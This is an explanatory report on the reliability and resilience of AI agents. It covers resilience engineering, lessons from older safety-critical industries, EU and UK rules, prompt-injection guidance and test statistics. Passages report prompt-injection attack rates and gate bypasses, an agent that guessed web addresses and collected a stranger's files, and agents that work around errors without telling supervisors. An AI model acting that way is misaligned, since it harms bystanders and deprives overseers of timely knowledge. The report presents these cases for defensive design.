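Degraded modes and lists of forbidden combinations protect against dangers that someone foresaw. *Resilience engineering*, a field that took shape in the 2000s, is about coping with dangers that no one expected. Its researchers study people at work, for example in emergency rooms, in space mission control and on the teams that keep large websites running.

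### Coping with surprises

Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, traces resilience to four abilities, which his 2020 slides define as responding to threats and opportunities, monitoring events inside and outside the organization, learning from what goes well as well as what goes wrong, and anticipating long-term changes in demands and resources. His 2015 article in the magazine HindSight, *Functional safety nets from a resilience engineering perspective*, explains that the abilities depend on one another. An organization that never learns will always respond the same way, which is enough only if its surroundings never change. Hollnagel doesn't count an aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system as a "functional safety net" because it can't learn on its own. The support company's mode-switching software wouldn't count either, for the same reason, however well it works.

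David Woods, another founder, separates several meanings of resilience, including robustness and *graceful extensibility*, in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015). A robust system withstands the disturbances its designers planned for. A gracefully extensible one can adapt when a surprise pushes it past that range, as an emergency room does when it reorganizes its work, staff and priorities after a mass-casualty event. The opposite of graceful extensibility is *brittleness*, a sudden collapse at the edge of what the system can handle.

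Suppose the support company's delivery firm goes bankrupt overnight. The fraud check works, the log is running and staff have rejected no drafts, so nothing triggers a lower mode. The agent reads the tracking database and tells hundreds of customers that their parcels will arrive on Thursday. An employee who hears the news can help by stopping the messages, borrowing two colleagues from the warehouse and getting permission to exceed the daily refund cap. The system's designers could have specified that response as a degraded mode only if they had first imagined the bankruptcy.

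*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes three ways this capacity breaks down. Demands can grow faster than people can respond, as happened when hundreds of Waymo cars needed help from the same staff during a power cut. Groups can pursue their own goals in ways that obstruct one another. An organization can keep using an old approach after the evidence has shown that it no longer works.

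In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods calls the ability to catch such problems "fundamentally human". The AI agents in the Cornell study complicate this claim, because they constantly improvised when their plans failed, showing the initiative that Woods considers essential. But he also warns that undirected initiative can lead people to work against each other, and he pairs initiative with *reciprocity*, the willingness to use some of one's own limited resources to help others do their jobs. An agent that guesses web addresses and collects a stranger's files to finish a summary is taking initiative without regard for other people's work.

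Resilience engineering conflicts with strict limits on agents. Woods argues that pressure to follow rules weakens people's ability to adapt, and an authorization gate is a rule that an agent cannot bend. The gate is meant to be rigid, because an attacker could exploit any freedom the agent had to improvise. Staff must have that freedom instead, with the authority to change a limit quickly through an account the agent can't use. Woods's evidence consists of case studies, which can show how people adapted but not how much safer a given amount of discretion makes an organization.

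### The case for borrowing from older industries

Many proposals for making AI dependable rest on an argument with two premises:

1. Aviation, nuclear power and computer networks became dependable partly through principles such as redundancy, least privilege and graceful degradation.
2. AI deployments resemble those systems in the ways that made the principles work.

If both are true, the principles should make AI deployments dependable too.

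Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, give a good statement of the case. They list seven principles that safety-critical industries share: redundancy, transparency, least privilege, fail-safes, *defense in depth* (layering different protections), *loose coupling* (connecting parts so that failures spread slowly and leave time to react) and *separation of duties* (letting no single agent control or misuse the system alone). They measure reliability in "nines", using

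*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of success. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Perfection is impossible, but each added nine cuts failures tenfold. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99.9%, provided that they fail independently.

Hendrycks and Mazeika overstate the first premise when they write that such concepts have let dozens of industries operate "without catastrophes". The Challenger space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor are counterexamples. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the industries would have been more dangerous without the principles. They also go beyond a checklist by treating safety as something that emerges from a whole organization, including its culture, incentives and deadlines.

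*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique is good enough, so AI needs defense in depth, where an accident requires every layer to fail at once. Defense in depth helps less when the layers share weaknesses, as redundant models do. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says AI companies should appoint a chief risk officer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals for "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to show that certain risks stay below preset thresholds. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends senior safety posts, honest reviews of near misses and rewards for "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical colleagues. It says such measures can improve safety but never solve it.

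The older industries are now applying their principles to AI. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, describes guidance and research in civil aviation and space in which an independently designed monitor checks a learned component, hard constraints bound it and a person supervises. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using AI in an airspace management system in September 2026, but controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. This is Sha's Simplex idea again, and it supports a narrower conclusion than the argument above, because it shows only how an industry with a trusted system can add an AI component to it. A company whose agent is the main system has nothing equally trustworthy to put around it. Several of the documents are also proposals or concept papers, not binding rules.

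Hollnagel thinks organizations should learn from others that do the same kind of work, but that lessons from completely different fields are probably less important. He observes that every industry seems to believe some other industry is doing better.

### How closely AI deployments resemble critical systems

The second premise is much weaker than the first. The table compares four conditions that helped the older industries.

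| Condition | Established critical systems | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers can define most correct behavior in advance | Exact for the software around the model, partial for the agent's goals |
| Pace of change | Slow, with technology that operators understand well | Fast, with frequent changes to models, prompts and tools |
| Failure rates | Engineers estimate them and compare them with explicit targets | Benchmarks give rates for narrow tasks; rates in everyday use are mostly unknown |
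| Incident reports | Aviation and nuclear power have established reporting and investigation systems | Companies and users publish some cases, usually without saying how much the agents were used |

The pace of change may matter most. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that US air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and that aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in 75 years. They quote earlier researchers who found that people in such organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which no developer can say about a large language model. An agent can also change overnight when its supplier updates the model, and Jenkins and colleagues list as an open research question what evidence should justify recertifying an updated agent.

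Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 mainly concerned how agents behave and only 14 concerned whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time. These counts measure the amount of work, not its quality, but they suggest that a company will find many ways to test its agent and few ways to decide when the results are no longer valid.

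Measured failure rates for AI systems are far less precise than the ones engineers use elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues cite the FAA's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Their customer-service test used only 26 tasks, because 24 of the benchmark's original 50 contained errors. Running each task five times gives 130 runs. Even if no run had contained a serious mistake, the true rate of such mistakes could still have been about 2%.

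Better models might close these gaps, though Woods says in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that he has warned about brittle autonomous systems since 1987, and that others have played down the problem by pointing to the next advance in AI. The recent evidence is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, agents became noticeably better at estimating their own chances of success and broke fewer rules, but their consistency from one run to the next improved little.

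These differences affect some principles more than others. Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting everything that might sink the ship. Similarly, a refund cap, a narrow credential or a backup the agent can't delete limits the loss whether the cause is an attack, a bad update or a model error, and nobody needs to know how likely each cause is. The value of redundancy, however, depends on how often the copies fail and whether they fail together. Experience from older industries therefore gives fairly strong support for limiting authority but only weak support for adding more models.

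### When safeguards cause accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow doubts that extra safeguards make complex systems safe, because warnings and safeguards add complexity, which can create new kinds of accident. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Redundancy can also encourage risk-taking. NASA launched Challenger in cold weather partly because managers relied on a second O-ring seal to hold if the first failed, but the failure of the first led to the failure of the second.

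Perrow concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect one another in ways nobody expected, and *tight coupling* means the effects spread too fast for people to intervene. An agent seems to have both if it has many tools and the people overseeing it take ten minutes to respond.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of Perrow's argument about redundancy but reject his pessimism. His theory puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most accident-prone group, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated accidentally and commercial aircraft have a very low accident rate. Perrow admitted that he might have judged the complexity of some systems by how often they had accidents. More importantly, complexity and coupling are design choices. Air traffic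 control divides the sky into sectors with limited connections, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it causes a collision.

Leveson and colleagues consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard. The support company could have a second model review every email the agent sends to an outside address, or it could take away the agent's ability to email outside addresses. Taking away the ability leaves less that can go wrong, whereas a reviewing model is another component that may itself read hostile text. But Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that simpler, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. Some agents also need to email strangers.

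Perrow's objection also partly applies to authorization gates, which are complicated too. In Muruaga's tests, mislabeling two tools was enough to let attacks through. A bad gate could be worse than none if a company gives its agent more authority because it trusts the gate.

Leveson also argues that accidents can happen when every component works, because components that each meet their specification can still be unsafe together. She told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed".

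An outage at Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for other websites, comes close to this. According to Cloudflare's report, its engineers changed the permissions on a database on November 18, 2025, to improve security. As a result, a routine query returned duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning system that detects bots. The software reading the file accepted at most 200 features, a limit meant to control memory use, and crashed when the file exceeded it. Many large websites were unavailable for about three hours.

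The permission change, the query and the limit each worked roughly as its designers intended. The crash was an ordinary fault, and graceful degradation would have contained it. Cloudflare doesn't need a fresh list of bot-detection features to deliver a web page, so the software could have kept using the previous file.

### People as the fallback

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page happened to fail at the same time. *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* observes that even the most experienced operators take longer to deal with a complex failure they haven't seen before. Plans for AI agents often have people take over as the last step, and those people may have much less practice than Cloudflare's engineers.

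The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, which are often the hardest. Operators lose practice because the machine does the routine work, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens. They are also poor at watching closely for long periods when almost nothing goes wrong. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training.

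Some recent evidence suggests that people can lose skills when they work with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

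Handovers cause trouble even for highly trained people. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) analyzes 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some cases, one automated system compensated for another's misbehavior until it was harder for the crew to recover the aircraft. Control could then pass to the crew late and abruptly, with so many alerts that they hid the signals the crew needed. Because something went wrong in all 18 cases, they can't show how often automation prevents accidents. But an AI agent that works around errors without reporting them could leave its supervisors with a similarly late and abrupt handover.

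Jenkins and colleagues say that to take over, a supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. A worker who has a stop button but sees only an agent's final summary doesn't have enough information.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can be a useful check on people, who get tired and overlook things. Suppose a laboratory inspector misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, only 6% of hazards get past both. The inspector may become less careful once the AI is there, but the pair would do worse than he used to do alone only if he missed more than two-thirds of hazards. The benefit is smaller if the two tend to miss the same hazards, and Radpour treats the difference between their errors as its main source.

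The support company's staff could stay in practice by regularly working without the agent. If lack of practice slowed them by a quarter, they could answer only 15 emails an hour unaided instead of 20, leaving room for three beyond the 12 urgent ones. Answering 5% of ordinary emails by hand would mean six emails an hour, or about 18 minutes of the team's time. An occasional hour in the lowest mode would also show whether the plan still works.

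### Losing the model

A company can lose access to its AI without any fault in its own system. The Cloudflare outage affected both ChatGPT and Claude, so a business that paid for one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Woods cites the failures at Amazon Web Services in October 2025, and then at Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare within about a month, as examples of how one breakdown can disable many seemingly unrelated services. A company choosing a second supplier therefore needs to know which cloud and network companies the two suppliers share.

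Suppliers also withdraw models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Businesses that used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept their access, but they had no control over whether OpenAI would keep it available.

A government can force a change too. After a dispute over limits on the military use of Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and it still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Unlike an outage, a legal order may have no end date, so a contractor can't rely on waiting for it to end. A contractor that must stop using a model has to find every place its software calls that model, including inside products bought from others,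 and then test a replacement.

The replacement model may accept the same requests but behave differently. If two models each handle 90% of a company's cases correctly, switching between them could change the result in anywhere from 0% to 20% of cases, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Instructions written for one model may also work less well with another. Rabanser and colleagues found that rephrasing a request without changing its meaning affects some models' performance much more than others'.

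One trial run of the new model isn't enough to find such differences, because agents don't even agree with themselves. Rabanser and colleagues score each task's consistency as

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores only 0.36. Current models had modest scores, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it.

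The support company should therefore test its backup model before it needs it, running the model several times on each past case and checking separately how it handles refunds, privacy and planted instructions. After a switch, the company can start the new model in drafts-only mode and let staff compare the drafts with what they would have written. The refund cap, the narrow credentials and the separate backups work the same way whichever model is running.

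## What standards and laws require

The support company can choose to cap its refunds and narrow its agent's credentials, but a law may also require it to. A law binds the organizations it covers. A technical standard is usually voluntary, although a law may reward companies that follow it. Government advice creates no duty by itself.

If the company has customers in the EU, data protection law requires security appropriate to the risk, including the ability to restore access to personal data after an incident. But the law does not limit how many customer records one credential may access.

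### The robustness rule in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets robustness requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit, or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that decides which customers may buy on credit would probably count as high-risk, but one that answers email and pays refunds probably wouldn't.

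The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers, the companies that develop a system or market it under their own name, may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans."

That sentence uses "may" twice, so a provider can comply without redundancy if it makes the system robust in another way. A plan that only shuts the system down seems to count as much as a set of tested degraded modes. The article also doesn't require the provider to specify which services must continue. Redundancy is a somewhat poor example for language models, because copies of a model make the same mistakes.

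A separate paragraph requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, which is close to the CERT idea of survivability. The attacks it lists include inputs designed to make a model err. A malicious email could plausibly be one, although the paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection by name. The article doesn't limit what a compromised system can reach.

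Article 15 sets an aim but no number. The provider has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't have to declare how often attacks succeed. Non-binding guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also leaves the provider to choose its own robustness measures and thresholds. It does recommend that the system alert the people responsible when its robustness is compromised, and be able to shut down automatically if they don't respond within a safe time. This mechanism suits AESIA's example of software that ranks employees for promotion, but would be much less suitable for a driverless car at a busy junction.

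### When the rule applies and who checks

Providers of high-risk AI systems don't have to comply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules, which were due to apply from August 2. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets new dates of December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It doesn't change the wording of Article 15.

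Systems already on the market by the relevant date can generally continue without meeting the new rules until their design changes significantly. Suppliers of agents replace the underlying model every few months, so the exemption won't last long for agents if that counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, an agent could stay exempt while its behavior changes completely.

For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance before selling the system, and public authorities can investigate afterward. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for that product, which often also involves an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they have followed official standards. The amended Act allows this only if standards or equivalent EU specifications also cover all the AI requirements.

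The amendment also lets a high-risk system satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. That law is closer to the three principles than Article 15 is, because it requires products to protect their essential functions even after an incident and to reduce an incident's impact. Most of its duties apply from December 2027, and the first standard supporting it was published on November 18, 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

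### The unfinished standards

Engineers need technical detail to test whether a system is "as resilient as possible". The EU leaves most of that detail to *harmonised standards*, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

In May 2023, the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to develop the AI standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, records that they missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that that standard's draft failed its first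 vote and drew 1,288 comments.

The standard on robustness seems to have returned to an earlier stage. In February, ETUC described a combined draft on accuracy and robustness that was about to go to the Commission. The *AI trustworthiness framework* entry in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, now lists robustness as a separate project that began on August 4, 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had planned to make the key standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, which ends in a few weeks.

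The cybersecurity standard is further along. DIN (2026) invited public comments on a draft until July 15, and publication is planned for January 2027. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, covers both direct and indirect prompt injection. It defines a "control" as a measure to "limit, contain, or manage the consequences" of threats or attacks over time. According to a note, controls help a system keep operating by reducing the spread of an attack, which amounts to limiting its blast radius. The draft also has clauses on red-team testing, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and the criteria for passing.

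The draft also states that it offers no "guarantees against all possible attacks". A provider that can't reasonably use a particular technique may substitute another if it justifies the choice in writing. That flexibility is sensible while the techniques are changing so quickly, but two providers could both follow the standard and end up with very different protection.

Outsiders can't easily judge the EU's AI standards while they are being written, because the drafting is confidential and drafts cost money. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request on November 27 for the Commission to be more open.

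### Banks that depend on outside AI

Financial firms already face stricter rules that cover their computer systems, with or without AI. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 17, 2025. Its definition of technology services is broad enough to include a language model that a bank rents over the internet.

Several of DORA's requirements resemble the limits engineers design for AI agents. Firms must restrict access to what approved tasks need. They must build network connections that they can cut instantly to stop a problem from spreading. When they restore backups on their own systems, they must use systems that are "physically and logically segregated" from the original. A similar rule would have helped PocketOS, which lost a database and its attached backups in a single deletion.

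If an outside service supports a critical or important function, DORA also requires the firm to have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its own business. A bank that buys AI from a large company is still responsible for its own compliance. European authorities can directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. If a bank uses such a company's model through one of those clouds, the authorities may therefore directly oversee the cloud provider but not the model developer.

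Under DORA, most firms set their own recovery times, test their continuity plans at least once a year and answer to financial supervisors. Some must also let professional testers attack their systems at least every three years. A few requirements have fixed numbers, such as the rule that central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, must be able to restore critical functions within two hours.

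British regulators start with the services customers receive rather than the computer systems behind them. Their binding rules require banks, insurers and some other firms to identify their important business services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, the "maximum tolerable level of disruption" to that service. The tolerance must include a length of time. Since March 31, 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Each firm sets its own tolerances, its board approves the assessment, and regulators can challenge it.

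Suppose a bank lets customers report stolen cards to an AI agent, and decides that nobody should wait more than two hours to have a card blocked. During an outage at the AI supplier, customers send 90 reports an hour and staff can handle 60. After six hours, staff have dealt with 360 of the 540 reports, and the next customer in line has been waiting for two hours. The bank therefore needs to restore the agent, start a backup or find more staff within six hours. If an outage at the supplier could plausibly last a day, the bank already falls short of its two-hour standard, even if no outage has happened yet.

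This is close to the specification that Knight, Strunk and Sullivan wanted, because it is clear when a firm has failed to meet it. However, time measures outages much better than compromises. A hijacked agent that still answers every customer within a minute would meet a two-hour tolerance. Firms may add other measures, such as the number of customers harmed, and should do so for agents.

### Government advice on agents

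*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (SP 800-160, volume 2), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most detailed official guide to surviving attacks. It is advisory for private companies. The 2021 edition defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions, which covers survivability and some of what Woods means by resilience.

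One of the guide's design principles is to assume that some resources are compromised. The guide describes 14 techniques, including redundancy, diversity, segmentation and privilege restriction. Another, *non-persistence*, means keeping a resource only for as long as it is needed. For example, the support company could discard each sub-agent after one email. The guide includes a method for choosing among the techniques, but it sets no minimum level of resilience and does not require an outside examiner.

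NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, its AI center asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including how to constrain and monitor what they can access. In February, NIST announced an agent standards initiative and published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorization. These documents collect ideas and set no requirements, but they address the right problem, because a gate can't enforce a narrow scope without identifying the agent making the request and whom that agent is acting for.

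In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to a database separately, but a language model receives both as text. The NCSC therefore warns that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, and advises designers to reduce its likelihood and limit its impact.

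In practice, this means using ordinary software to constrain the model's actions, and withholding privileged tools from a model while it reads material from outsiders. If the remaining risk is too high, the NCSC suggests that the task may not suit a language model. Withholding tools is difficult for the support agent because every email comes from an outsider. The company would need something like the form without free text described earlier, so that the model reading the email isn't the one that can issue refunds.

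Other governments give similar advice. In December 2025, cyber agencies from the US, Australia and several partner countries published principles for using AI in systems that control equipment in places such as power plants and waterworks. They recommend keeping people responsible for safety decisions and planning how to keep critical operations running if the AI fails. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, advises companies to restrict an agent's tools and data before deploying it. Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a numerical limit on how much an agent may put at risk.

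### Numerical targets in functional safety

The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Kind | What it sets | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, not yet applicable | An aim | Usually the provider; an outside assessor for some systems |
| Draft EU cybersecurity standard | Voluntary standard, unfinished | Tests and criteria for passing | The provider or its assessor |
| DORA | Law | Tests, and mostly recovery times that the firm chooses | Financial supervisors |
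| UK impact tolerances | Binding regulators' rules | A number that the firm chooses, and a test | The firm's board and regulators |
| NIST's cyber-resiliency guide | Advice | An aim and a choice of techniques | The organization itself |
| NCSC article on prompt injection | Advice | An aim | Nobody |

No text in the table sets a maximum failure rate for an AI system. Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants do have such limits. Their main standard, IEC 61508, sets them at four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) for equipment whose job is to prevent accidents. The middle column below applies to equipment that has to act no more than once a year, and the last column to equipment in frequent or constant use.

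| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once a year without an automatic shutoff valve, and the plant can accept one overflow in 500 years. The shutoff system must fail no more than once in 500 demands, a probability of 0.002, so it needs to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2. Higher levels also require assessors with greater independence: a colleague who didn't work on the system may be enough at SIL 1, while SIL 4 requires a separate organization. The standard is voluntary, but regulators often treat it as good practice.

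The table's column for failures per demand assumes at most one demand a year, but an attacker decides how many emails to send an AI agent. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the human competition, which would fall within SIL 2 in that column. If one malicious email arrived each hour and the same rate held, the agent would have 0.005 dangerous failures per hour, which is 500 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

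The failure rates in IEC 61508 mainly cover random hardware failures, such as a worn valve. Software faults lie in the design, so the standard recommends development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL) instead of asking engineers to calculate a failure rate. The 2010 edition highly recommends graceful degradation at SIL 3 and SIL 4, and recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. An international specification on functional safety and AI was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

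Regulators might still be reluctant to set a maximum failure rate for agents, since testers can't easily verify a very low one. They could set numerical limits on the blast radius much sooner. An inspector can check a $2,000 daily refund cap by reading the settings and attempting a refund that exceeds it, without knowing anything about the model.

Under EU payment rules, a bank may skip the usual identity check on contactless card payments only for amounts up to €50, and must ask for it again once a running limit of €150 or five payments is reached. Understanding what the rule does doesn't require an estimate of how often cards are stolen. A similar rule for AI agents could limit how much money they may move, or how many people's records they may open, before a person or a separate system has to approve more.

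## What can be measured and what can be guaranteed

A refund cap is easy to inspect, but nobody can quickly confirm that an agent obeys planted instructions less than once in a million emails. Sellers and engineers may call a system "secure" on either basis, so it helps to ask what kind of evidence supports the claim.

### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
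| Proof under assumptions | A sub-agent can never reach a resource that its parent could not | Every case, including the worst, while the assumptions are true |
| Success rate in a test | A gateway blocked all 544 attempts at data theft | A rate for similar attempts on the same version |
| Prediction from a model | DPASA would deliver 52% to 94% of publications under attack | Comparisons between designs; the absolute figures depend on estimated inputs |
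| Expert judgement | A customer record has a blast score of 0.72 | Rough priorities |

Three of these examples come from Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain. One system can therefore have a proof, a test result and a set of informed guesses, and the proof doesn't make the guesses more reliable.

Sanders, whose team modeled DARPA's survivable military system, reviewed the usual methods for assessing security in 2007 and found problems with all of them. Design guidelines can improve security, but they don't measure it. Formal methods use mathematics either to prove absolute security, which is usually impossible, or to find particular flaws. Red teams find flaws too, but their samples are too small to establish a rate. Probabilistic models can make predictions, but they require numerical estimates of how attackers behave.

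To get those numbers, the team analyzed a database of known vulnerabilities and varied its assumptions over the ranges it expected. This method can show that one design beats another under many assumptions, but not how often real attacks will succeed. Sanders's criticism of formal methods is fair for whole systems but too harsh for small parts, because a proof that refunds stay under a cap is useful even if nobody can prove that the company is secure.

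*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and blast radius. The probability follows the same formula as repeated attack attempts, with a chance *h* of harm at each step. If *h* is 0.1%, the probability is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. (The paper describes this growth as faster than proportional, but the formula makes it slightly slower.) If the true value of *h* is 0.01%, the probability over 100 steps is 1%. The paper acknowledges that *h* is hard to estimate, because harmful actions are rare and attackers try to make past estimates wrong.

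### What a clean test record shows

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. For no failures in 544 trials, it is 0.55%, or about one in 180.

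The support agent receives 120 emails an hour, or about 1.05 million a year if they arrive around the clock. The table shows how many serious failures a year would still be consistent with a clean test.

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on failure rate | Serious failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 544 | 0.55% | 5,800 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 105 |
| 1.05 million | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3.15 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

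Showing that the agent has a serious failure in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without one. If one serious failure occurs during the test, the number rises to about 47,000. The agent could process 30,000 emails in just over ten days, but staff who spent 30 seconds checking each result would need 250 hours.

A long record without failures also gives only limited assurance about the future. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, an agent that has completed *n* tasks without failure has a (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1) chance of completing the next *n* without failure, which is about 50% when *n* is large.

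These calculations treat each trial as independent evidence, which is often wrong. For example, removing one forbidden pair of actions from the rules let 217 of Muruaga's 544 attacks (39.9%) succeed. That one rule had decided all 217 cases, so they were closer to one test than to 217. The 0.55% bound is therefore too optimistic, even for attacks like those in the benchmark.

Results also depend on whether a test counts scenarios or actions. *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) defines one measure as the share of test scenarios with a violation and another as the share of actions that comply with the rules. An agent that takes 50 actions in every scenario and breaks a rule with one of them scores 98% on compliance, although every scenario contains a violation. The paper also recommends resetting the system between trials, since leftovers from one trial can affect the next.

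### Attackers and updates

Even 30,000 independent trials would provide little evidence about attacks. If one wording in a million makes the agent hand over a customer's record, a random sample of 30,000 wordings has only a 3% chance of including such a wording, but an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

In a test of *RATION*, a system for controlling agents' access, the measured success rate depended on the choice of attacks. On a set of telecom tasks, attacks not designed against *RATION* succeeded 6.4% of the time. When the researchers used an automated search that could learn from up to 200 runs per task, the rate rose to 15.7%. Neither figure is an upper limit, because a more skilled attacker or a search with more runs might succeed more often.

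A model update also restarts the count, because the old trials describe an agent that the company no longer uses. If the supplier updates the model every two months, the support agent handles about 175,000 emails between updates. Even if it handles all of them correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 58,000, or 18 failures a year. The old results give some reason to expect similar behavior, but the company can't add them to the new count without evidence that the update didn't change the relevant behavior.

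### Very high reliability

Aircraft engineers have faced a harder version of this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program at that limit would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

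Engineers can try to use earlier test results to predict how a program's failure rate will fall as they fix more bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. The method is even less suitable for a retrained language model, because retraining can fix some behavior while damaging other behavior.

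They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. AI agents are closer to this exception than flight controls are, because a company can run thousands of simulated copies at once.

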